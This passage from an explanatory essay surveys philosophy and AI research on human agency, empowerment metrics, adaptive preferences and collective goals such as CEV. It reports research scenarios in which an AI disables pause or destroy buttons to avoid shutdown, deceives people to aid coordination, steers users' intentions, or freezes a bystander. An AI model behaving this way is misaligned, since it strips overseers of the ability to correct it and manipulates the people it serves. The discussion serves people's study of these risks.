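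His readers objected that rules that reliably made life better might have to be too complicated for people to understand. An AI that could foresee the results of every set of rules would also, in a sense, be choosing the results when it chose the rules. And just as gravity still applies when a child falls out of a window, an AI that never made exceptions would have to let some people come to serious harm that it could easily prevent. Yudkowsky says only that other kinds of help should be at least as good as this one.

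### When nothing needs doing

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if technology had solved nearly all their practical problems. Machines would do the paid work, but Bostrom thinks many leisure activities could also lose their point. Someone who goes to the gym for her health could take a pill instead. Someone who likes choosing furniture would find that an AI could predict more accurately than she could which pieces she would enjoy. Even parents might wonder whether a machine would bring up their children better.

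He also describes what could remain. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial purposes, as players do in a game. A climber who could take a helicopter to the summit still has to climb if her goal is to reach it on foot. Other people and traditions can provide purposes too. If your grandmother would like you to look after her garden yourself, sending a robot does not give her what she wants.

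People who hold the agency view disagree about whether such purposes are enough. If what matters is exercising skill and judgement, Greta can have a good life playing chess and restoring old boats. If her choices must affect something serious, a life of games will not be enough, because little depends on whether she wins. Her neighbours could still need her company and affection, so some of her choices would still matter however well the AI ran the town. But people might want human help less if they grew used to more patient machines.

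The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of *enfeeblement*, in which people forget how to run their own civilisation and become passengers on a cruise ship operated by machines. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) thinks people could also suffer a deeper loss, that of the capacity to care about things. He treats care as a set of skills that people keep only by using them.

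In the campaign to save a library, a resident first notices that she would miss it, which takes what Rousse calls *receptivity*. She then finds words for why it matters, joins a campaign that may fail, and makes and keeps promises to her neighbours. If an AI secures the library before she hears it might close, she keeps the library but has no occasion to do any of this. Rousse argues that values develop through such activities, rather than already existing in people's heads for an AI to look up.

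People who have lost interest in most things pose a difficulty for the satisfaction view, because they have few preferences to frustrate. An AI that scored itself by the share of people's wants it met would score very well in a town where people wanted little more than food.

Rousse's argument is philosophical, and he does not measure how quickly people lose these skills or whether they would find other uses for them. Many retirees, for example, take up gardening or music. His distinction between *catering*, which gives people what they ask for, and *caring*, which helps them develop, is also hard to apply without deciding what is good for them. He cites Brian Christian's observation that a good caregiver often goes against someone's immediate preferences, as good parents do, but Williamson's humanoids also do this. Rousse acknowledges that care can serve bad ends, since drug cartels care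 about their operations, and says that ethical care must also respect autonomy.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him does not reduce his satisfaction. Elster thought this could not justify giving the grapes to someone else, because the fox stopped wanting them only when he could not have them.

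Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation, which the fox doesn't intend, from two other changes. A person may deliberately train herself to want less, as Stoics do, or she may learn from experience, like a fox who has eaten the grapes and found them sour. These cases can look alike from outside, but they tend to differ when the restriction goes away. If the grapes come within reach, a fox who had merely adapted will probably want them again, while one who has tasted them still won't.

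An AI could try something similar by giving Greta's council its powers back for a few years. If residents then wanted to keep the powers, their earlier contentment was probably adaptation. If they wanted to return them, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have made an informed choice or might have found governing tiring because they were out of practice. After two generations under the AI, the trial might be weak evidence of what the original residents would have chosen.

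Amartya Sen argued that a hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so measures based on satisfaction make severe deprivation look milder than it is. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Martha Nussbaum described badly malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who did not think of themselves as malnourished. They complained much more after a government programme taught them about their situation, so a measure based only on satisfaction would count the programme as having made them worse off.

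Such arguments can be patronising. Outsiders may call a woman's preference adaptive simply because they do not share it. Uma Narayan argues that some women who live under restrictive customs know exactly what they lose by following them, and comply because they get security or standing in return. Treating these women as dupes ignores their judgement. An AI might make the same mistake on a far larger scale if it decided that contented people's preferences were false and began to correct those preferences.

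Nussbaum's own approach offers a partial reply. She wants governments to secure *capabilities*, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, and to leave adults free not to use them. Someone who chooses to fast when she has enough food is in a different position from someone who is starving. By this standard, Greta should be able to take part in running the town even if she would rather restore boats. Nobody has to decide whether her contentment is authentic before offering her the option. Someone still has to judge which options are important enough to secure, and people convinced they don't need those options may resent paying for them.

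Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, considers AI that helps to create the wants it satisfies. Such a system can become extremely good at meeting people's preferences while narrowing them. An AI assistant might also faithfully pursue its user's stated goal while gradually making it harder for her to change that goal. Ruan therefore counts agency as part of value. She asks whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and can refuse or leave, revise their aims, and help govern the systems that shape their choices.

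Several of these conditions apply to Greta whether or not anyone induced her wants. She cannot help govern the AI, and she could leave only if another town worked differently. Ruan also holds that gains in one area cannot make up for falling below a basic threshold in another, so more entertainment would not make up for lost autonomy. That would rule out the trade Greta's town has made if the town has fallen below the threshold. But Ruan's framework is conceptual and she leaves its calibration to later work, so she does not say how much control is enough. She wants affected people to help set the thresholds, but a town used to the AI might set the one for agency very low.

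### What people are owed

Suppose Greta's town still holds elections, and the AI fills in her ballot. It votes as she would have, and she never finds out. The result is the same, and she avoids queuing, which she dislikes. Many people would say the AI has still wronged her, because the vote was hers to cast. Similarly, a neighbour who borrows your car without asking has overstepped, even if you would gladly have lent it and he returns it with a full tank.

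The self-rule view explains this reaction. The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguishes caring about a person's welfare from respecting her authority over her own life. Doctors in many countries must accept a competent adult's refusal of a blood transfusion, even if she will die without it and they think she is making a terrible mistake. The satisfaction view might explain this rule by her strong desire to refuse, and the protection view by the danger of letting doctors overrule patients. On the self-rule view, the decision would be hers even if doctors were always right about what was good for her.

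This view has difficulties too. Its defenders must specify who is competent to decide, and where one person's authority ends and another's begins. It also fits private decisions better than public ones. In a town of 20,000 people, Greta's vote would almost never have changed the result, so she had very little control over the library even before the AI arrived. She did have an equal share in the decision and a chance to persuade others. The AI has taken both away, but from all residents equally, so it has not made her inferior to any of them.

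People also use control to harm one another. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold point out that humans readily ignore the suffering of strangers, and that powerful AI could amplify this. Price and Vold conclude that, for safety, we should want machines that are ethically as well as intellectually better than us. This leads to two problems. The *getting started problem* is how to tell machines what to aim for when we are confused and divided about it ourselves. The *destination problem* is that morally superior machines might guide us so effectively that we lose our autonomy.

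Such machines might, for example, stop us from favouring our own group. Price and Vold note that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when societies banned slavery and child labour. But they wonder whether people want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo" whose fences are so well placed that nobody notices them.

They illustrate both problems with an AI that allocates resources in a health system. It could be fairer and more efficient than people, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. The self-rule view helps here because, on that view, it matters who has the right to make each decision. Doctors have no right to govern their patients' lives, so taking away their discretion need not deprive anyone of self-rule. Patients might even gain more self-rule if they could see and challenge the AI's reasons. Similarly, banning slavery took from slaveholders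 a freedom that consisted of control over other people.

This removes only part of the conflict. An AI that stops someone from attacking her neighbour protects the neighbour's control over his own life, but one that stops her from climbing a dangerous mountain or spending her savings on an unlikely business protects only her. Public decisions are less clear, because a council that votes to cut spending on a distant suburb is both governing itself and harming other people. Price and Vold do not say how to distinguish self-government from harm to others, though they think the problem will get harder as AI improves.

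### Control that an AI could take back

Suppose Greta decides that she does want control, and the AI agrees at once. It returns the council's powers, and when the council votes to close the library on Sundays, the library closes. The AI could take the powers back at any moment, but it doesn't want to.

The philosopher Philip Pettit would deny that this makes the residents free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he revived an old idea that freedom is *non-domination*, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices at will. His central example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never beats him and lets him do as he likes, but the slave is still unfree because everything he does depends on the master's goodwill. He may have to watch the master's moods and avoid offending him.

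Isaiah Berlin observed that a prisoner does not become free by adapting his preferences so that he no longer wants to leave. Pettit adds that the prisoner does not become free by charming the guard into unlocking the door, either. The guard still decides whether the door opens, even if the prisoner changes what he or the guard wants.

Whether the AI has satisfied Greta's preference therefore depends on what she wanted. If she wanted the council's decisions to take effect, her preference is satisfied as long as the AI doesn't override them. If she wanted nobody to be able to override them without the residents' consent, even a sincere promise of restraint isn't enough, and the AI would have to lose that power. On the satisfaction view, the AI's power counts as a loss to Greta if she minds it, whereas Pettit would say that she is unfree even if she doesn't.

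Critics think this gives too much weight to a remote possibility. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule a small community but loathes the idea and lives alone in the hills. It seems odd to say that his neighbours are unfree just because he is strong. On Kramer's account, the probability that the giant will interfere is what affects their lives, and that probability is tiny. A defender of Pettit can reply that the neighbours could do nothing if the giant changed his mind, so they enjoy their way of life only because he permits it.

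An AI might blur the difference between being unwilling to change a rule and being unable to. A human master can always change his mind, but engineers might someday prove that an AI would never revise a particular rule. The rule would then constrain the residents' lives much as gravity does, and they would not have to worry that the AI might change it. But someone would still have written the rule, and if the company that built the AI could rewrite it, the residents would depend on the company instead. If nobody could rewrite it, they would be living under a decision they could never change.

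Pettit faces a similar question about states, which are also far stronger than any of their citizens. He thinks a state need not dominate people if they share control over it through elections, courts, and other ways to contest its actions. But while a state needs officials to carry out its orders, an AI that runs its own power stations and factories may not need people for this, in which case it could ignore a vote against it.

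The residents would be better off if they kept a way to enforce their votes. They could divide the town's work among several AI systems that check one another, though the systems might cooperate against them. Or they could keep a switch that turns the AI off. The switch brings back the conflict that Price and Vold describe, because a cruel majority could use it too. It is also useful only if the residents can manage without the AI. If the AI runs the farms and hospitals and nobody remembers how to do the work, they will not dare to turn it off.

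## Making human agency the target

An AI that follows Greta's preferences will protect her control over the town only if she wants control. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that this safeguard is too weak, because an AI that serves people's intentions can also change those intentions. They want AI systems to preserve human agency as a separate goal, even when nobody asks for it.

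### How serving intentions could narrow them

An AI that needs people's approval has to predict what they will approve of, which is easier if they have a few simple goals. It can therefore do better by solving harder problems or by steering people towards simpler goals. It can steer them without seeking power or lying. People may not notice, because feeling in control is a poor guide to being in control. If someone gives you the idea of lifting your arm, you feel that you did it yourself, although you would know at once if they lifted it for you.

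Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with simulations in which a person chooses 10,000 times between four actions that are equally rewarding on average. In one simulation, outside influences push the value of each action up or down at random, and she keeps choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever action it estimates she values most, and each recommendation makes that action slightly more valuable to her. The AI's influence is only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but she ends up choosing a single action almost every time. An AI given only her starting values also narrows her choices, though by less.

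Such a weak influence can matter because random pushes mostly cancel out. After n random pushes of size one, a value will typically be about √n from where it started, while a steady push of 1/200 per step moves it by n/200. After 10,000 steps, the random pushes have typically moved the value by about 100 and the steady push has moved it by 50. After 40,000 steps, each has moved it by about 200. The AI's push stays steady because it keeps recommending what it has already made more attractive.

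The researchers built this influence into the model, so the simulation does not show that an AI would learn to influence people. It also counts an option as lost when the person stops choosing it, so someone who tries four restaurants and settles on a favourite would be counted as losing options. Limiting how far the AI could change each value preserved the options, a result Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

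Carroll and colleagues' later theorem supports part of the argument, but only for real-time reward and under some conditions. Mitelut and colleagues' claim that AI optimisation necessarily changes people's intentions is too strong, since several of the other objectives did not lead the AI to influence Bob. The preference-model test in the Claude study found no clear effect in either direction. Neither that study nor the interviews with daily users followed people long enough to see whether their options narrowed over the years.

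### A forward-looking definition

Mitelut and colleagues define agency by what a person will be able to pursue later. Each goal that would be good for her has a value f, which depends on how much it would benefit her and how well she could achieve it. Her agency is the sum of these values. Before acting, the AI predicts what each value will be afterwards. If a value would fall, the AI multiplies the new value by a penalty factor ζ, so that a big gain on one goal does not easily outweigh losses on the others. It does the same for everyone else its action affects, and adds the result to its score for doing what the user asked.

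Suppose Greta has three goals worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 12 and reduce the others to 2 each. The plain sum rises from 15 to 16. If ζ, the penalty factor applied to reduced goals, is 0.5, those goals count for 1 each and the total is 14, so the AI should leave things as they are. But suppose the action would raise one goal to 16 and destroy the other two. The total is 16 whatever ζ is, because zero times ζ is zero. The formula was meant to prevent large gains from justifying the complete loss of a goal, but it doesn't. Subtracting a penalty for the size of each loss would fix this.

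A harder problem is that the AI would have to predict the effects of each action on billions of people. Mitelut and colleagues accept that doing this perfectly may be impossible and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a start.

### Counting what a person can bring about

An older measure avoids judging which goals are good. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined *empowerment* as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and later states of the world:

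E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A the action and S′ the later state. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which measures how much knowing the action tells you about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose actions, so empowerment measures the influence the agent could have, whatever it actually does. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes it as essentially a count of the different states that an agent's actions can lead to. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that count.

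Suppose Greta's council can choose any of eight budgets, which gives it log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If the AI rules out four of them, the council has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and if only one budget is left, it has none. Giving the council more ways to select the same eight budgets adds nothing. If the AI ignores the council and picks a budget at random, all eight remain possible, but the council has zero bits because its vote makes no difference. It also has zero bits if the AI enacts the budget it predicts the council would have chosen, which is Greta's situation. Empowerment therefore measures her loss even though her preferences are satisfied.

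### Helping without knowing what people want

An AI can try to increase someone's empowerment without knowing her goals. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed this as a way to assist people in *AvE*. Empowerment is formally defined as a channel capacity, which is hard to compute, so they used a simpler substitute based on how widely the final states vary when actions are random. They tested the method with real users on a simulated remote-control task.

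*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and what happens later. The measure therefore depends on the person's habits. If Greta can enter any of eight rooms but always goes to the same one, her empowerment is 3 bits and her effective empowerment is zero. An AI trying to increase her effective empowerment would have a reason to make her habits more varied if it could influence them, whether or not she wanted variety.

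Both versions also count options nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an AI maximising empowerment can prefer to give people broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal they might have. For example, the AI could let the council choose among 1,000 colours for the street lamps (about 10 bits) rather than let it decide whether to close the library (1 bit).

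Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring goals back in. For each goal g that a person might have, the AI estimates V(g), the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes. Her power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

If she can achieve any one of eight goals for certain, she again has 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in total, gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

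They tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. In all five training runs, a robot trained only to increase her power learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

This approach does not fully solve the problem of the street lamps. The formula gives every goal the same weight, so if each colour is a possible goal, the lamps are still worth about 10 bits. Designers would have to leave those goals out or give them less weight. A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), suggests that an AI could learn which goals people actually have and weight them accordingly, but then the AI would be inferring preferences again.

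An AI that allows for human mistakes is more considerate in some ways. It asks people to confirm orders (once before obeying, in an example with a 10% error rate) and avoids overwhelming them with choices. With the squared probabilities above, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably a person picks the option that serves their goal. This is about 19 options if β is 3 but only about 6 if β is 2. So if years of relying on AI have made people worse at choosing, the AI should offer them fewer options. It would also have a reason to help them improve, since people who choose better have more power.

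### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI that empowers its user may disempower someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this *bystander disempowerment*. They measure it as how much lower the bystander's effective empowerment is with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant, added up over time. They prove that it happens when the assistant's actions help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment often enough that her losses outweigh any gains elsewhere.

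They tested this in 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids. A user and a bystander each tried to reach a series of goals, with boxes and walls in the way, while an assistant helped only the user. One assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often each disempowered the bystander, compared with an assistant that acted at random.

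| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander, and the researchers think this is because it treated her movements as interference. The other assistant's calculations already treated her movements as random, so it had less reason to freeze her.

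Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have freed her. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, she would not count as harmed, so this measure also depends on the choice of baseline.

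The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the first kind of assistant disempowered the bystander, this increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user also lost a significant part of her reward. The simulated people never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant, whereas real bystanders might complain or move the boxes back.

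A sum also allows the AI to take away one person's last choice if someone else gains enough. Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by scoring a group as −Σ 2^(−W), where W is each person's power in bits (leaving out an adjustment that evens out power over time). If two people have two options each, the group's score is −(½ + ½) = −1. If the AI leaves one person with a single option and gives the other a million, the score falls slightly below −1, so the AI should not do it.

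The protection is weaker in a larger group. Three people with two options each score −1.5. If one is left with a single option and the other two gain a million options each, the score rises to about −1, so the AI should make the change. The 2026 paper multiplies W by a factor ξ and shows that, among n people who start with two options each, no gains to the others can make up for one person's loss if 2^ξ is at least n. For a town of 20,000, ξ would have to be above 14, and the AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

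### How well chatbots support agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 language models treat people's agency, using six behaviours. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers narrowed these to 500 good and varied ones. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded each reply out of 10, deducting points for each fault. For example, a reply lost 7 points if it gave the full answer to a student who had asked only for guidance. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

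| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life choice to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 34% |
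| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or adviser | 33% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%. They scored 60% on deferring important decisions, compared with 18% for xAI's. Newer models were not always better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94% on maintaining social boundaries, and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, were from 2025, so these scores may be a poor guide to their successors.

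The researchers also asked 468 people to grade 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58. Individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, so people differ a good deal about what supports agency. Each test was a single exchange in English with an imaginary user, and it did not measure whether anyone gained or lost agency. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against trying to maximise the scores.

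### Choosing to have fewer choices

People often give up options for something they value more, as when they marry or take out a mortgage. If Greta lets an AI manage her savings and can stop it at any time, she loses little agency on any of these measures. Permanent choices are harder to handle. Suppose she can choose between eight ways of living, which gives her 3 bits, and a religious community offers a ninth that requires a lifelong vow of obedience. While the offer is open, she has log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Once she takes the vow, she has 0. An AI that maximizes the sum of her power over the years would therefore offer her the vow only if it expects her to decline. Heitzig and Potham reach a similar conclusion about giving people the means to harm themselves.

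On the self-rule view, the AI would wrong her, because the vow is hers to take. An exception for decisions she made freely and carefully might help, but then the AI would have to judge which decisions those are. A smaller version of this question arises in HumanAgencyBench, where a chatbot loses points for making a decision the user explicitly asked it to make.

The means to harm others also give a person more options. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to be even less willing to provide them than to provide the means of self-harm, because its score gives extra weight to people with little power. But the AI has no beliefs about what anyone wants, so if a chemist and a poisoner ask for the same substance, it has to rely on its general model of how people behave. Mitelut and colleagues exclude the poisoner's plan by counting only goals that promote well-being, but someone then has to decide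 which goals do.

### Who measures agency

Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to make such judgements, because people will not be able to predict how the actions of a much more intelligent system will affect them. But if feeling in control proves little, an AI could dismiss people's complaints that they have lost control. It could also overestimate their control by measuring the wrong things. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explains that the calculation needs a "sensor", which selects the parts of the future that count. If the sensor covers Greta's house but not the town hall, she will seem to have plenty of control.

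A measure of power can also give an AI reasons to deceive people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI using their measure might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped people coordinate and achieve more of their goals. They suggest adding a penalty for such deception.

None of these measures protects much against induced wants. Empowerment measures only the effects of a person's actions, not how she got her aims. If an AI trains Greta to want just one of the eight budgets, her empowerment is still 3 bits. Her effective empowerment would fall if she started choosing that budget every time, but it would also fall if she had settled on that budget after thinking about it.

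### Restoring agency under dependence

These measures handle dependence better. An AI that maximises empowerment has a reason to give Greta's council its powers back, even if the residents are content and nobody has asked for them, because this would raise the council's empowerment from zero to 3 bits. The definition from Mitelut and colleagues also counts gains in agency, but its special penalty applies only to losses. An AI following it would therefore protect a council that still has its powers more strongly than it would help one that had already lost them.

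But the residents could have a lot of power on these measures and still depend completely on the AI. Suppose they can choose any of eight policies while the AI carries out their orders, which gives them 3 bits of power, but could manage only two without it. The AI gains nothing directly by teaching them to run the town themselves. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against people's power. If it assumed a 1% chance of simply failing, and lessons would let the residents manage four policies without it, the lessons would add only 0.01 bits to their average power. The AI would skip the lessons if the time spent teaching reduced the residents' power by more than that.

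Dependence on the AI could even leave the residents without an off switch. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, both of which it can disable. It will usually disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. It will usually leave the pause button working, unless people are too likely to use either button or would have much less power without the AI. In Greta's town, the AI runs the farms and hospitals, so the residents would have much less power without it, and it might disable both buttons.

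### Power after extinction

After extinction, nobody can act, so human empowerment is zero whatever the AI does. An AI with this target therefore has no reason to restore the forests, repair the cathedrals or carry out any other wish of the dead. If it still has frozen embryos, it might be able to create people with power, but whether it should depends on how it combines empowerment across people. To maximise the total, it should create as many people as it can, as long as each has some power, whereas to maximise the average, it should create only a few and give them as much as possible.

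In Heitzig and Potham's group score, every person contributes a negative amount, however powerful she is. Ten people with 3 bits each together score −1.25, nine score −1.125, and an empty world scores zero, the highest possible score. If "people" means whoever is alive at the time, then by this score the AI should never create anyone and would have a reason to let humanity die out.

Heitzig and Potham's model avoids this by using a fixed list of people. If someone on the list dies, she loses her power and the score falls, so the AI has a reason to keep her alive. But a list drawn up in 2030 would leave out everyone born later, and someone would still have to decide whether Daniel's nine copies belong on it. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics and with who counts as human, and they leave both unresolved.

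## What "humanity's goals" could mean

An AI with a list of everyone alive in 2030 would know whom to serve, but not what they want as a group. If it asked them all, it would get more than eight billion answers, many of them conflicting. People talk about humanity's goals, such as ending hunger or reaching the stars, but there is no official record of them. Before an AI can pursue these goals, its designers have to decide what kind of thing humanity is and whether it can have goals at all.

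There are at least five ways to understand the phrase:

- *Sum:* humanity's goal is whatever best satisfies its members' preferences when someone adds them together. This requires people with preferences and a way to compare one person's with another's.
- *Overlap:* humanity wants what people's extrapolated volitions agree on. This requires enough agreement for an AI to act on.
- *Group agent:* humanity wants what it has decided through its own institutions, as a company does. This requires institutions that can decide for everyone and carry out the decision.
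- *Fair process:* humanity's goal is whatever a fair procedure would produce. This requires participants and some standard of fairness.
- *Potential:* humanity's goal is to achieve the best future open to it. This requires open futures and a way to rank them, but nobody has to want the best one.

Designers may adopt one of these readings without noticing. Baum and Slavkovik point out in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that research on value alignment often combines many people's values only implicitly or indirectly.

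### Adding up preferences

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single combined view for an AI to discover. Designers have to decide whose values count, how to find out what those values are, and how to combine them. Different decisions produce different results. Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs some initial rule before it can consult anyone.

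Even one person's values depend on how the AI measures them. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would speed, but one that asked how she thought she should drive would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6%, meaning people care slightly more about the future than the present, to infinity, meaning they don't care about the future at all. Some of this variation came from differences in what the studies covered, but much of it seems to have come from their methods.

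Suppose the AI measures everyone's preferences perfectly, and humanity consists of three equal groups. They must decide which project the AI should do first.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Restore wild land | Extend human life | Settle other planets |
| Group 2 | Extend human life | Settle other planets | Restore wild land |
| Group 3 | Settle other planets | Restore wild land | Extend human life |

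Groups 1 and 3 prefer restoring land to extending life. Groups 1 and 2 prefer extending life to settling planets. Groups 2 and 3 prefer settling planets to restoring land. Each project therefore loses to another by two to one, although every group has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

The AI could hold a vote between two projects and then put the winner against the third. But in this case, the project left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes chooses the result.

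In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a cleverer voting rule would not fully solve the problem. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, and he wanted such a rule to meet three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. And no one person should always get her way. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet all three.

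Giving points for each place in a person's ranking, for example, avoids cycles but breaks the second condition. Suppose three people rank restoring land first, extending life second and settling planets third, while two people rank extending life first, settling planets second and restoring land third. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, extending life wins with 7 points, against 6 for restoring land and 2 for settling planets. If settling planets then turns out to be impossible and the AI removes it from the list, restoring land wins by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about the two remaining projects. An AI that writes the list of options could therefore change the winner by adding an option that has no chance of winning.

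Arrow's theorem still allows majority voting to give a consistent ranking in some cases, such as when people disagree only about how much land to restore and each prefers amounts closer to her own ideal. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. An AI that knew how strongly people felt might find that Groups 1 and 2 only slightly prefer extending life to settling planets, while Group 3 cares about settling planets a great deal.

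But then the AI must compare the strength of different people's feelings, and some people refuse to trade certain values at all. In one of Baum's examples, one person thinks that nobody may ever pollute excessively, and another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive. The AI cannot add up these values if it treats both as infinitely strong, and if it limits their strength, it misrepresents what both people believe.

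### Strong and weak agreement

In CEV, a wish becomes more coherent as more people share it and as they hold it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. Opposition makes it less coherent, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

He gives no formula, but we can illustrate the idea by multiplying the share of people by the strength of their preference (from 0 to 10) and its clarity (from 0 to 1). If the 60% have a strength of 1 and a clarity of 0.5, they score 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30. If the 10% have a strength of 8 and a clarity of 1, they score 10 × 8 × 1 = 80. Favoring the 10% seems right if the majority would mildly enjoy a new airport and the minority would lose their homes to it. It seems less attractive if the 10% are fanatics who have never doubted their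 views. Extrapolation might change some fanatics' minds but leave others just as certain.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect agreement. The wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, but the wishes of people who love everyone, as Gandhi and Martin Luther King did, add up. He also thinks many disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. If the volitions still don't cohere, he would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try the steps in a second order. If that also failed, the AI should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

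Agreement after reflection might not be good, either. Baum cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned that people should stop having children. If everyone's volition led to the same conclusion, the overlap would include human extinction. Baum doubts this would improve on what people thought before they reflected. Someone who accepted Benatar's argument would disagree, so calling the result a failure requires a standard other than the overlap.

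### Why CEV starts with everyone together

An AI could instead extrapolate each person's wishes separately and give each person what they would want for themselves. Yudkowsky thinks humanity might do well to end up with this arrangement but should not start with it. Programmers would have to decide in advance where one person's wishes end and another's begin, and people whose wishes were extrapolated separately would have no way to revise those rules together. He thinks humanity could start with a collective procedure and later choose an individual one, but could not do the reverse.

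Yudkowsky uses infants as an example. A six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult human, because that plan exists in her genes and her parents' minds, not in her own mind. An AI that extrapolated only her own wants might turn her into a very intelligent being that never became recognisably human. Yudkowsky would let everyone's volitions count in deciding whether this was acceptable. He admits that later people might condemn him for subjecting infants to the majority.

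A minority can object that the majority may treat it badly. Yudkowsky worries that only 20% of people might care about fairness. The other 80% could then allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, or could vote to exclude the 20% from the procedure. He calls this a real possibility. Christian Rovner, an early reader, said he was uncomfortable that CEV did not rule such things out, since some rights should hold whatever the majority thinks.

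Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and that programmers who write in the rights they believe in impose their own view on everyone else. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority to have power over him because of an inalienable right that they believed in and he did not. Rovner answered that he wanted people's rights to give them power over themselves, not over him. Yudkowsky said that this already assumes an individual procedure, and that choosing one for all of humanity is the kind of decision he thinks programmers should not make. He guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also conceded that if Rovner's libertarian view is correct, a design that permits coercion is a mistake, even given the case for caution.

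This is a reasonable argument against a long list of rights, but it is weaker against a rule that nobody may lose their place in the procedure. Yudkowsky prefers a collective start because people can correct mistakes later. Once the 80% have excluded the 20%, the 20% cannot correct anything. A rule against exclusion would therefore protect the ability to correct mistakes, which he values most, though someone would still have to decide who had a place initially.

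### Humanity as a group agent

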